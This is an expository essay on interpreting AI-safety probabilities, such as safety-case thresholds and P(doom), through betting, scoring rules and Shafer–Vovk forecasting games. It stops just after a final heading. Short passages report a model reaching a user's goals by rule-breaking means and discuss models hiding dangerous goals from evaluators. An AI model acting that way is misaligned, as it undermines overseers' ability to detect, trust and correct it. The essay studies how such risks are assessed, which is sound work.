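# Interpreting Probabilities About AI Safety Through Betting and Forecasting Protocols

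## What a probability about AI safety claims, and what a bet adds to it

People who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence often attach probabilities to statements about its safety. A developer may put the chance that a system causes serious harm below 1 in 10,000. A researcher may put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10%. One old way to give such a number meaning is to treat it as a price, so that whoever states it offers to bet at the matching odds. That person can then lose money, and other people can test the probability by betting against it. Here, a protocol is a fully specified game of this kind, with rules for who states a probability, who may bet against it, what settles the claim and who pays whom. The player called the Forecaster states the probabilities, and the player called the Sceptic bets against them to test them.

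### Three claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under the definition in *Safety Cases* (2024), the estimated probability that the AI systems cause a catastrophe during a deployment must fall below a threshold, for example 0.1%. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a numerical case for an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. Its top claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss above 10 million dollars, any death, or more than one casualty.

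Claims about a model's hidden aims usually come in words rather than numbers. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe its new Claude Mythos Preview had "dangerous coherent goals" that would raise the risks under study. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes the company as "fairly confident" that the model's bad behaviour came from attempts to finish a user's task by unwanted means, not from an unrelated hidden goal. Four months later, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for misalignment in high-stakes settings (models acting against their developer's intentions where much depends on them). One reader could take "fairly confident" to mean 75% and another 97%, but anyone who had to quote odds would have to choose a number.

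P(doom) informally means someone's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, adding "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, described the term as "suddenly mainstream" by October. People also use extinction probabilities to make decisions. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) weighed the case for mathematicians working on AI safety and estimated that cutting the probability by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. His calculation depends on a tenth of a percentage point of extinction risk being a definite quantity.

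### Frequency, propensity and degree of belief

On the frequency reading, the probability of an attribute in a group of cases is the share of the group that has it. This works for insurers but causes problems for events that happen only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, which comes up heads with frequency 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Human extinction is an extreme case because anyone able to count human extinctions will always count zero.

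The frequency reading also gives no reason to prefer one group over another. A man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether he is counted among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. The robotics company could likewise count all coding agents, all agents built on the same model, or only agents working under its own controls, a group with one member. Some frequentists instead identify the probability with the share of trials in which the event would occur if the trials were repeated endlessly. Nobody can run such a series, and it is doubtful that there is any fact about what an endless series of first encounters with very powerful AI would contain.

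On the propensity reading, a probability is a physical tendency of a set-up, like the tendency of a single radium atom to decay within some period. This looks more promising because a one-off event can have a propensity. But physicists learn the atom's probability of decay from a well-tested theory and from enormous numbers of similar atoms, and no theory of that quality covers AI companies, governments and models that do not exist yet. Hidden goals pose a different problem, because Claude Mythos Preview already had dangerous goals or lacked them when Anthropic wrote its sentence. The propensity was therefore 0 or 1, and the uncertainty came entirely from what the people studying the model did not know.

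The remaining interpretation is degree of belief, where the number measures how confident a particular person is. It fits all three claims, and Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends this use for one-off events, including AI destroying humanity. But anyone can state a degree of belief without risking anything, so this interpretation needs a way to measure one.

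### Probability as a price

Bruno de Finetti, a twentieth-century Italian mathematician, proposed measuring belief by what a person will pay. Your probability for an event is *p* if you would buy or sell, at price *p*, a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Shafer (2018), in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, points out that the older classical interpretation also treated probability as a ticket price, but considered the price correct in itself, regardless of who was willing to pay it.

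The words "buy or sell" do most of the work. The Forecaster names *p*, and only then does the opponent choose a number of tickets *s*, positive to buy and negative to sell. With *x* standing for 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, the opponent's gain is

$$s\,(x-p)$$

Suppose the Forecaster believes 0.3 but quotes 0.5. The opponent can then sell the Forecaster tickets at 0.5 that the Forecaster values at 0.3, for an expected loss of 0.2 on each. If the Forecaster quotes 0.1 instead, the opponent can buy tickets at that price, and the Forecaster's expected loss is the same. Since the Forecaster does not know which side the opponent will take, quoting a price either above or below the believed probability risks a loss.

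Neither the safety case nor Hubinger's post gives a single price, though. Someone who claims "less than 1 in 10,000" should be willing to sell, for 1 dollar, a ticket that pays 10,000 dollars if the harm occurs. Hubinger's ">10%" is an offer to buy at 0.10 per dollar of payout, and it leaves open the price at which he would sell. *Uncertainty measures* (Cuzzolin, 2021) describes imprecise probability, a theory in which a person has a highest buying price and a lowest selling price, which can differ. De Finetti's probability is the special case where the two are equal.

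A price also merges two numbers that safety engineers often keep apart. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats confidence in a case's top claim as a degree of belief of its own, separate from whatever the claim asserts. Take an engineer who is 90% sure that the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000, and who gives a 10% chance that the argument is broken and the real figure is 1 in 100. The engineer's fair price for the ticket is

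$$0.9\times 0.0001+0.1\times 0.01=0.00109$$

or about 1 in 900. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Barrett and colleagues list the missing confidence assessment among the open objections to their own draft, and anyone selling tickets on the claim would have to supply one.

The definition has practical problems, several of which affect small probabilities. A ticket that pays one dollar and is priced in whole cents cannot distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from zero. A larger prize fixes this but introduces a distortion, because a large sum means more to a poor bettor than to a rich one, so their prices will differ for reasons unrelated to belief. De Finetti wanted to keep the prizes small, but Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who developed a similar theory in the 1920s, observed that people may not bother about trifles. Philosophers therefore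 often measure the prize in utility, the value a person places on an outcome, or ask only which price the person regards as fair, whether or not any bet takes place. The second approach avoids many practical problems but loses the discipline of having money at stake.

### Sure loss, and what coherence leaves out

A Forecaster can set inconsistent prices. Suppose the Forecaster prices a ticket on "the agent causes unacceptable harm" and a ticket on "the agent causes no unacceptable harm" at 0.6 each. The Sceptic sells the Forecaster one of each for 1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the Sceptic pays out 1.00 and keeps 0.20 whatever happens. If the prices were 0.4 each, the Sceptic would buy both tickets for 0.80 and collect 1.00. A set of bets that loses money however events turn out is called a sure loss, or Dutch book. The Forecaster avoids one only if the two prices add up to 1.

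Coherent prices are prices that allow no sure loss. In Cuzzolin's presentation of de Finetti, an opponent picks any events *A*₁ to *A*ₙ and any stakes *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, positive or negative, and the Forecaster's total gain is

$$G=\sum_{k=1}^{n} c_k\,\bigl(P(A_k)-1_{A_k}\bigr)$$

where the last term is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Coherence requires that *G* is never negative in every possible outcome, nor positive in every one. Prices that break the rules of probability always permit a sure loss, and John Kemeny proved the converse in 1955: prices that obey the rules never do. The contradiction can hide better than it does in the 0.6 example. Imagine a Forecaster who gives 0.10 to the first serious incident of the year falling between January and March, 0.10 to its falling between April and June, and 0.15 to its falling somewhere in the first half. The Sceptic buys the half-year ticket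 for 0.15 and sells the two quarterly ones for 0.20. If an incident comes in either quarter, the payment the Sceptic collects covers the payment the Sceptic owes, and the 0.05 stays in the Sceptic's pocket regardless.

Coherence is a weak requirement because it doesn't require probabilities to fit the facts. A Forecaster who assigns a probability of 0.0001 to harm and 0.9999 to its absence is coherent, and so is a Forecaster who swaps the two figures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person could even be certain that a particular sentence rules the universe and still be immune to any Dutch book.

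A bettor who has the Forecaster's information, and possibly more, can provide an outside standard for judging the Forecaster's probabilities. Suppose the real chance of harm is 1 in 100 and the Forecaster sells tickets for 1 dollar that pay 10,000 dollars if the harm occurs. A bettor who knows the real chance expects to get back 100 dollars for each dollar spent. The Forecaster's price is badly wrong, even though the Forecaster would keep the dollar 99 times out of 100. Shafer develops a second reading of betting odds that addresses such errors directly. On this reading, probabilities are good if no betting strategy can use them to multiply the money it risks by a large factor. Calibration is another outside standard, under which events given a 10% probability should happen about 10% of the time. Similarly, Ramsey held that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome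 is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. That standard is harder to apply to a P(doom), which concerns one event rather than many similar cases.

### Scoring rules

A bet needs an opponent. A scoring rule does without one: a sponsor promises the Forecaster a reward that depends on the stated probability and on what then happens. The obvious rule, which pays *p* if the event occurs and 1 − *p* if it does not, goes wrong at once. A Forecaster who believes 0.1 expects 0.82 from saying so and 0.90 from saying 0. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which stating one's real probability maximises one's expected reward. The two standard ones are the logarithmic and the quadratic rule:

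$$S_{\log}=x\ln p+(1-x)\ln(1-p)\qquad\qquad S_{\text{quad}}=-(x-p)^2$$

Both scores are zero at best, and a sponsor can add a fixed fee to make taking part worthwhile. For a Forecaster whose real probability is *q*, the expected quadratic score works out as

$$-(p-q)^2-q(1-q)$$

The Forecaster's statement affects only the first term, which is best at *p* = *q*. For the logarithmic rule, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives *q*/*p* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), and again *p* = *q*. With a real probability of 0.1 the expected scores are:

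| Stated probability | Logarithmic | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.470 | −0.0981 |
| 0.10 | −0.325 | −0.0900 |
| 0.30 | −0.441 | −0.1300 |

For very small probabilities, the choice of scoring rule matters a great deal. Suppose the Forecaster believes the probability of harm is 1 in 1,000 but states 1 in 10,000. At a million dollars per point, this understatement has an expected cost of 81 cents under the quadratic rule, which gives the Forecaster little reason to be honest, and about 1,400 dollars under the logarithmic rule. But the logarithmic rule also creates a huge liability. If the harm occurs, the Forecaster who said 1 in 10,000 owes 9.2 million dollars, and a Forecaster who said 0 owes an infinite amount.

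Scoring rules are closely related to bets. If the Forecaster is offered a tiny ticket on the event at every price between 0 and 1, and buys all those priced below *p*, the total profit is *xp* − *p*²/2. Doubling this and subtracting *x* gives the quadratic score. So whatever prevents a ticket from paying out will usually prevent a scoring rule from paying out too.

### What a protocol has to fix

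The designer of a protocol has to specify five things, and can get any four of them right but still get the fifth wrong.

1. The exact claim. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later writes of AI destroying us by 2030. A ticket on extinction within the decade would still be live in 2035, five years after a ticket on extinction by 2030 had expired, and the two should not have the same price.

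2. The settlement, meaning the rule and the event that decide whether the claim counts as true for payment. A careful author could define a hidden goal precisely and still have no way to settle the bet, because a model that conceals its aims well may leave the same record as a harmless one. Delay is a milder version of the problem. Barrett and colleagues count harm over the whole life of the products written with the agent, so a claim about three months could take years to settle.

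3. A payment that both sides can receive and value. Extinction is a clear enough event, and it leaves nobody to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in the UK who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, backed the world to end, for a prize of a million pounds. Whoever took that bet could have offered almost any odds in complete safety, so the odds carried no information about the end of the world.

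4. What the bettor knows. A price that holds up against the general public may be free money for an employee who has read the model's test transcripts. If the rules keep the employee out, the price has survived only the people least able to beat it.

5. Whether the bet or the forecast can change the outcome. Someone who stakes a large sum on sleeping well tonight may lie awake because of it. Safety forecasts can act on events through their readers: a company that sees a 20% chance of serious harm may cancel the deployment, the harm then never occurs, and the forecast scores badly even if 20% was the right figure for the deployment as planned.

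## A game in which a sceptic tests a forecaster

One winning bet is weak evidence against a Forecaster, because the bettor may have been lucky. Glenn Shafer, a statistician at Rutgers University, and the mathematician Vladimir Vovk based their account of probability on a longer game, in which a Sceptic bets against a series of forecasts and tries to get rich without ever going into debt. The game gives "exploit" an exact meaning and shows that whether a Sceptic can exploit a forecast depends on what that Sceptic knows.

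### The rules

The Sceptic starts with a capital of 1. Each round *n* has three moves, and all the players see every move as it happens:

1. The Forecaster states a probability *p*ₙ for an event.
2. The Sceptic chooses a stake *s*ₙ, the number of tickets to buy (or, if negative, to sell) at the price *p*ₙ.
3. Reality, the game's name for whatever decides the outcome, reveals *y*ₙ, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not.

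The Sceptic's capital becomes

$$K_n=K_{n-1}+s_n\,(y_n-p_n)$$

and may never fall below zero, whatever the outcome. A Sceptic who buys must be able to pay for the tickets, and a Sceptic who sells must be able to pay out on them, so the stake has to stay within

$$-\frac{K_{n-1}}{1-p_n}\;\le\; s_n\;\le\;\frac{K_{n-1}}{p_n}$$

(Shafer prints the two denominators the wrong way round in his 2018 paper.) Three rounds might go like this:

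| Round | Price | Sceptic's move | Event | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | buys 2 tickets | occurs | 2.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | sells 1 ticket | occurs | 2.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | buys 5 tickets | does not occur | 1.60 |

If the Sceptic stops here, the betting score is 1.6. The capital was 2.6 after the first round, but the score in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (Shafer, 2023) depends only on the money the Sceptic has at the end. Shafer also forbids borrowing and requires a Sceptic with several accounts to report them together. A Sceptic who opens 20 accounts of 1 dollar each, loses all the money in 19 and turns the last dollar into 20 therefore has a score of 1.

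In *Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021), the bettor is only making a point, so the sums can be tiny or imaginary. The only firm requirement is to declare each bet before the outcome is known. Using such small or imaginary sums avoids some of the problems with de Finetti's tickets, such as rich and poor bettors valuing the same prize differently. Neither player needs to plan ahead. Shafer imagines a weather forecaster who decides on a whim each morning whether to forecast rain or temperature, and a Sceptic who keeps one running account across all the bets. A Sceptic could do the same with a developer's forecasts about successive AI models, even if nobody knew at the start what the later questions would be.

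### How rich a Sceptic can get by luck

The French mathematician Jean Ville worked out in the 1930s how often a large score can come from luck alone. Suppose the Forecaster's probabilities are right, meaning that the event in round *n* occurs with probability *p*ₙ given everything the players know when they bet. The Sceptic's expected gain in that round is then

$$s_n\bigl[p_n(1-p_n)-(1-p_n)\,p_n\bigr]=0$$

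No choice of stake changes this, so the Sceptic's expected capital stays at 1 for as long as the game lasts.

Now let the Sceptic aim for a capital of *C* and stop betting on reaching it. Write *q* for the chance of getting there within *N* rounds. In those cases the Sceptic finishes with at least *C*, and in all the others with at least zero, because debt is against the rules. The expected final capital is therefore at least *qC*. But it is also exactly 1, so *q* is at most 1/*C*. Nothing in the argument depends on *N*, which gives Ville's inequality:

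$$\Pr\,(K_n\ge C\ \text{for some}\ n)\;\le\;\frac{1}{C}$$

The bound holds even if the Sceptic watches the results come in, changes tactics and quits when furthest ahead. It can't be made any tighter, because a Sceptic who spends everything on tickets priced at 0.01 has a 1 in 100 chance of multiplying the money by 100.

In *Logic of subjective probability*, Vovk (2023) turns this into a theory of what probabilities mean, which he calls the martingale interpretation, after the mathematical name for a player's capital in a fair game. Sceptic's capital *K*ₙ measures how far the outcomes have discredited the Forecaster. Vovk borrows a scale from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, on which a capital above 10 is strong evidence against the forecasts and one above 100 is decisive. If the Forecaster's probabilities are right, the chance that the capital ever exceeds 100 is at most 1%.

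The test can discredit a forecaster but can't prove the forecasts are good, because a Sceptic who fails to get rich may have used a poor strategy, and someone may later find a better one. Vovk speaks of something approaching objective probability only when a published theory produces the forecasts and has survived serious attempts to beat it, as with the genetics of colour-blindness. He doesn't call the forecasts of individuals and groups objective, because their quality can drop suddenly for many reasons.

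One outcome cannot provide decisive evidence against a single forecast of 10%, because the Sceptic can multiply the money by at most 10 if the event occurs and by at most 1.11 if it does not. One occurrence could provide much stronger evidence against a forecast of 1 in 10,000, because it could multiply the Sceptic's capital by 10,000. For probabilities that are neither very small nor very large, Shafer says we must imagine the forecast as one of a long run of similar forecasts about similar events. I think this concedes a good deal to the frequentists, because someone has to decide which events count as similar.

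The need for a long run also shows when two forecasters disagree. Vovk proves a version of what he calls Jeffreys's law, under which two forecasters who keep giving different probabilities cannot both survive. The Sceptic bets against each of them from a separate account. If they give probabilities *p* and *q* to an event, let

$$H=\sqrt{pq}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}$$

which equals 1 only when *p* = *q*. There is a strategy that multiplies the geometric mean of the two accounts by exactly 1/*H* in every round, whatever happens. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, *H* is about 0.9756. After 187 rounds the mean exceeds 100, so at least one of the forecasters stands decisively discredited. After one round it has reached 1.025, and two people who disagree about a one-off event get only the one round.

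### Two readings, and what the Sceptic knows

Shafer distinguishes two readings of a betting rate. In the offer reading, which is de Finetti's, a person who says 0.3 will trade at 0.30 with anyone. In the testing reading, the number is a prediction that no strategy for betting at the person's prices will multiply the capital it risks by a large factor. Unlike an offer, this prediction can turn out to be true or false, and a Forecaster can make it without trading with anybody.

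As it stands, though, the prediction is nearly always false. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses a coin, covers it and offers even odds. People who have not looked have no advantage, but a person who peeks can double their money every time and multiply it by more than 100 in seven tosses. The testing reading therefore has to specify the Sceptic's information and predict only that no strategy *using that information* will succeed. Shafer accepts this, and judges forecasts "relative to the knowledge and skill of whoever is doing the testing". De Finetti's offer needs a similar restriction, because he meant his prices for people who know the same things as the person naming them, not for anyone at all.

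The restriction matters even for the ordinary rule for updating probabilities. Suppose a Forecaster gives 0.20 to an audit flagging a model, and 0.02 to the audit flagging it and the model later causing a serious incident. If the audit flags the model, the Forecaster applies the rule and moves the probability of an incident to 0.02/0.20, or 0.10. Shafer shows that a Sceptic could beat this new price only if the old ones were beatable too. Instead of buying an incident ticket at 0.10 after the flag, the Sceptic could buy one ticket on "flag and incident" for 0.02 before the audit and sell a tenth of a ticket on "flag" for 0.02. The pair costs nothing and has the same payoffs as the later purchase, which are nothing if there is no flag, a loss of 0.10 if there is a flag without an incident, and a gain of 0.90 if there are both.

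But this argument fails if the Sceptic learns more than the flag, for example by reading the auditors' notes, and buys only if the notes look bad. Nobody could have arranged that purchase in advance with the earlier tickets, because it depends on what the notes say, which the Sceptic did not yet know. In that case, 0.10 may be a bad price to offer the Sceptic.

### A bettor with a better signal

To see how much a bettor can earn from extra information, suppose a Forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 in every round, for events that occur half the time. Before each bet, an insider receives a private signal that is right 80% of the time. When the signal points to the event, the insider's probability for it is 0.8.

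The insider should not simply maximise expected profit. That would mean staking everything each time, and the chance of surviving 50 rounds without a wrong signal is about 1 in 70,000. Since winnings multiply from round to round, the sensible aim is to maximise the expected logarithm of the capital, a rule that John Kelly published in 1956. Kumon, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian logistic betting strategy against probability forecasting*, derive the stake. For a bettor with probability $\hat p$ facing a price *p*, the number of tickets per unit of capital is

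$$\nu=\frac{\hat p-p}{p\,(1-p)}$$

Here that is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2 tickets, costing 60% of the insider's money. When the signal points the other way, the insider sells 1.2 tickets instead. A correct signal multiplies the capital by 1.6 and a wrong one by 0.4, so the expected growth per round is

$$0.8\ln 1.6+0.2\ln 0.4\approx 0.193$$

If 40 of the 50 signals are correct, as expected, the insider's capital grows about 15,000-fold. Each extra mistake divides the result by 4. The insider has about a 6% chance of making 15 or more mistakes, and with exactly 15 still ends up with 15 times the starting money.

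The Forecaster's probabilities are coherent and calibrated, and a member of the public who lacks the insider's signal has an expected gain of zero at any stakes. The forecast of 0.5 is right given public information, but far from the probability that the insider's signal supports.

In each round, Kelly's stake multiplies the bettor's capital by the probability the bettor gave to what happened, divided by the probability the Forecaster gave it. The logarithm of the final capital is therefore the bettor's total logarithmic score minus the Forecaster's.

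Sceptics can also win without inside information. Kumon and colleagues tested the Japan Meteorological Agency's rain forecasts for Tokyo from 2009 to 2011. Their strategy used only the agency's stated probability and whether it had rained the day before. Part of the record looks like this:

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 334 | 10 | 3.0% |
| 20% | 217 | 24 | 11.1% |
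| 50% | 123 | 67 | 54.5% |
| 80% | 40 | 36 | 90.0% |

The agency avoided forecasts near 0% or 100%, and the strategy made money by betting on probabilities more extreme than the agency's. A Sceptic who had guessed beforehand that events forecast at 20% would happen 11% of the time would have multiplied their capital about 500-fold on the 217 days in that row alone. The exercise is weaker as a formal test than it looks, because Kumon and colleagues widened their strategy's range after seeing which setting would have done best on the same data, and Shafer's rules require the bettor to commit first. Still, the table leaves little doubt that the agency's forecasts were biased.

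### Insiders in real markets

Some employees of AI companies trade on what they know. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report from early 2026 on one such case. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, told staff that the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", including Polymarket, a site where people trade tickets on real events. OpenAI named neither the employee nor the trades, so outsiders cannot calculate a betting score.

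The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, used confidential business information to make more than 1.2 million dollars on Polymarket. According to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026), one alleged bet was that the singer D4vd would be Google's most-searched person of 2025, when most traders gave this a "near-zero probability". Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that Spagnuolo's lawyers moved to dismiss the charges in September. The same arithmetic applies to bets on AI safety. The insider in the worked example needed many rounds because the price was 0.5 and the signal was often wrong. At a price of one cent, a person who knows the answer multiplies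 their stake by 100 in a single bet.

*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) summarises attempts to measure trading on inside information across Polymarket. In one, Gómez-Cram and colleagues examined 1.72 million accounts and concluded that 3.14% of them were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. They flagged 1,950 accounts as possibly using non-public information. In another, Mitts and Ofir found about $143 million of profit in trades whose size, timing and success did not look like random speculation. These statistical flags cannot prove that anyone had inside information, since a very good forecaster using only public information might trigger them too.

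Prediction markets have been ambivalent about insiders. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that Polymarket and Kalshi, a rival exchange, courted people with inside knowledge as a source of "signal". A company that wants its own staff to test its safety forecasts doesn't need a real market, because a betting score means the same in play money. It could give employees play-money accounts and publish the results.

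### Why people refuse bets

Someone who believes 0.5 may sensibly refuse to trade at 0.5, because a stranger's wish to bet is itself evidence. Suppose one bettor in five has the 80% signal and the others buy or sell at random. If a bettor asks to buy, the Forecaster should work out how likely the event is given that request. With a share λ of insiders, the answer is

$$0.5+0.3\lambda$$

or 0.56 when λ is 0.2. By the same reasoning, the probability after a request to sell is 0.44. A Forecaster who wants to break even must therefore sell at 0.56 and buy at 0.44, and now has two prices, much as in imprecise probability. If everyone who turns up is an insider, the prices become 0.80 and 0.20, and the insiders have nothing left to gain.

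Refusing to bet is poor evidence that someone's stated probability is insincere. An outside researcher who gives 50% to a claim about an unreleased model can reasonably decline to bet with the people who trained it. We can infer from the refusal that the researcher did not mean the 50% as an offer to bet with everyone at those odds.

### Forecasting by bookkeeping

So far the Forecaster has had to speak first. Suppose instead that the Sceptic must publish, before each forecast, how many tickets they will buy at every possible price. Call this rule *S*(*p*), and let it be continuous, so that a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the stake. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2018), in *Defensive Forecasting*, prove that the Forecaster can then stop the Sceptic from ever making money. The proof takes three lines:

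- If *S*(*p*) is zero at some price, the Forecaster announces that price. The Sceptic bets nothing and gains nothing.
- If *S*(*p*) is positive at every price, the Forecaster announces 1. The Sceptic buys tickets for 1 that pay at most 1.
- If *S*(*p*) is negative at every price, the Forecaster announces 0. The Sceptic sells for nothing tickets that may have to pay out.

A continuous function that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative must pass through zero, so these cases cover every possibility. The Sceptic's capital can never rise, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

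The insider's 15,000-fold gain disappears under these rules, because it depended on hiding the signal until the Forecaster had announced a price. When the signal points to the event, the Kelly stake is zero at a price of exactly 0.8. The Forecaster can therefore infer the signal from the published rule and announce 0.8 without losing any money.

Against a Sceptic who has no signal to reveal, the Forecaster learns nothing about the world but is still safe. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives an example in which the only test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. The Forecaster can start with 0 and then repeat the previous outcome each round. Outcomes of 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 get forecasts of 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Every outcome except the last becomes the next round's forecast, so after *T* rounds the two averages differ by at most 1/*T*. An analyst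 could pass this test by giving an AI incident a probability of 1 in the month after each incident and 0 in every other month. But a Sceptic free to choose another strategy could ruin that analyst at the first incident, having bought unlimited tickets on it at a price of 0.

Better tests force better behaviour, up to a point. To secure calibration, Vovk and colleagues imagine a crowd of small Sceptics, each betting only when the forecast falls near a particular value. Combining and simplifying their stakes gives

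$$S_n(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(p-p_i)^2}{4\sigma^2}\right)(y_i-p_i)$$

Each past error is weighted by how close its forecast was to the candidate *p*, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If events given about 30% have been happening more often than that, the weighted sum tends to be positive around 0.3. The Forecaster searches for a value of *p* where the sum is zero. In one trial, the method forecast 1,000 random bits, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones, with no advance information about either change. The forecasts stayed close to 0.5 at first, dropped fairly quickly once the zeros began, and climbed again after the ones began, pausing around 0.5 on the way.

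Perdomo and Recht prove the stronger result that, for a chosen family of tests, forecasts of this kind produce a record that looks as if each outcome had been the toss of a coin with exactly the stated bias. The average discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, whether or not the outcomes were random. They distinguish this guarantee about the past record from the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Forecasts about a new kind of AI system need that assumption, and a record of past forecasts cannot establish it.

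The theorem fails if the Sceptic's rule is not continuous. The statistician Philip Dawid described a Reality that waits for each forecast, then makes the event occur if the forecast is below 0.5 and not otherwise. A Sceptic who buys one ticket when the forecast is below 0.5, and sells one when it is 0.5 or above, gains at least 0.5 in every round. This rule jumps from buying to selling at 0.5, so there may be no price at which the stake is zero. Vovk and colleagues reply that their Forecaster's prices would move ever closer to 0.5, where a Sceptic who can read prices only to finite precision could not tell which side of 0.5 they were on. Adding a little randomness to the forecasts also solves the problem.

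A forecast can therefore be safe from a class of bettors without being informative. *Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) mentions a forecaster in the Netherlands who gives a 50% chance of rain every day of the year. This forecaster is roughly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. To show that the forecasts are uninformative, the Sceptic must be able to bet using other evidence about the weather, such as how the sky looks.

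### Which bets a probability is safe for

Grünwald's own theory starts from the idea that a probability can be reliable for some uses and unreliable for others. He considers someone who knows that an event has an overall probability of 0.9 and then observes a second variable *V*. The event may depend on *V*, but the person doesn't know how. If they allow for every possible dependence, the probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so observing *V* seems to have destroyed information. Grünwald suggests ignoring *V* and continuing to say 0.9. He calls this safe because, for any bet whose terms do not depend on *V*, the expected result is exactly what the person would calculate using 0.9. This guarantee assumes that the overall probability of 0.9 is correct, and it doesn't hold if somebody offers different bets for different values of *V*.

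An insurer of AI deployments could lose money by pricing at a probability that is correct as an overall rate, if its customers have information it lacks. Suppose 10% of deployments end in a serious incident, and the insurer sells tickets for 0.10 that each pay 1 if a particular deployment has one. Suppose also that internal testing gives a bad result for one deployment in five, and that half of these deployments, but none of the others, go on to have an incident. The insurer has never seen the test results. Customers who insure every deployment get back 0.10 per ticket on average, so the insurer breaks even. Customers who have seen the results and buy only after a bad one get back 0.50 on average, so the insurer loses an average of 0.40 per ticket.

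Grünwald would like every statistical analysis to state which inferences it can safely support, though he admits his theory is still too complicated for this to become normal practice. A developer who puts the chance of harm at 1 in 10,000 could start with a sentence saying whether the figure is meant only for bets with outsiders who would insure every deployment, or also for bets with engineers who know which deployments to worry about.

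## Failure rates and numerical safety cases

Claims about failure rates suit the betting game better than most safety claims, because every use of the system gives the Sceptic another round. If an agent handles hundreds of tasks a day, a Sceptic may need only days to discredit a false claim about its failure rate. But many safety cases concern harms too rare to expect during testing, and a Sceptic would need more rounds than anyone can play to discredit a false claim about those.

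### Betting against a failure rate

Suppose a developer claims that an AI agent fails on at most 1 task in 1,000. The developer should then be willing to sell, for 0.001, a ticket that pays 1 if the next task fails. A Sceptic who suspects a rate of 1 in 100 buys tickets before every task. The Kelly stake costs 0.9% of the Sceptic's current capital, and the two possible results multiply that capital by

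$$\text{failure: }\frac{0.01}{0.001}=10\qquad\qquad\text{success: }\frac{0.99}{0.999}\approx 0.991$$

With 2 failures in 100 tasks, the betting score is 10² × 0.991⁹⁸, or about 41. Other results give:

| Failures in 100 tasks | Betting score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 41 |
| 3 | 416 |

If the developer's claim is true, the Sceptic has at most a 1 in 41 chance of ever reaching 41, by Ville's inequality. The limit also holds if the agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because the tickets then cost more than they are worth on average.

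The Sceptic can lose money even when the claim is false, by betting on the wrong alternative. A bet on 1 in 100 makes money in the long run only if the real rate is above about 1 in 255. If the agent fails once in 300 tasks, more than three times the claimed rate, this Sceptic gradually loses almost all their money. Someone who bet on 1 in 300 would typically have 20 times their starting money after about 1,800 tasks. A Sceptic who is unsure can split the starting money equally among bets on 1 in 500, 1 in 300 and 1 in 100, and report the total. This total is always at least a third of what the Sceptic would have had by putting all the money on the best of the three bets.

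The Sceptic may stop after 100 tasks if the score looks convincing, or continue for another 1,000 if it doesn't. Ville's inequality holds in both cases because it bounds the chance that the score ever reaches a given level.

Ordinary significance tests don't allow this freedom. Shafer recalls that Joseph Rhine's laboratory, which studied extra-sensory perception in the 1930s, stopped testing each subject once the success rate looked significant, then combined the results. The usual measure of significance is the p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the claim being tested is true. Someone who checks the p-value after every observation, and stops once it is low enough, will eventually reject even a true claim.

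The freedom reduces the possible payoff. A Sceptic who had fixed the number of tasks at 100 could have staked everything on "two or more failures". That event has a probability of about 0.0046 at the claimed rate, so the bet would have paid about 216 instead of 41. If only one task had failed, though, this Sceptic would have had nothing left to bet.

### Betting tests of AI systems

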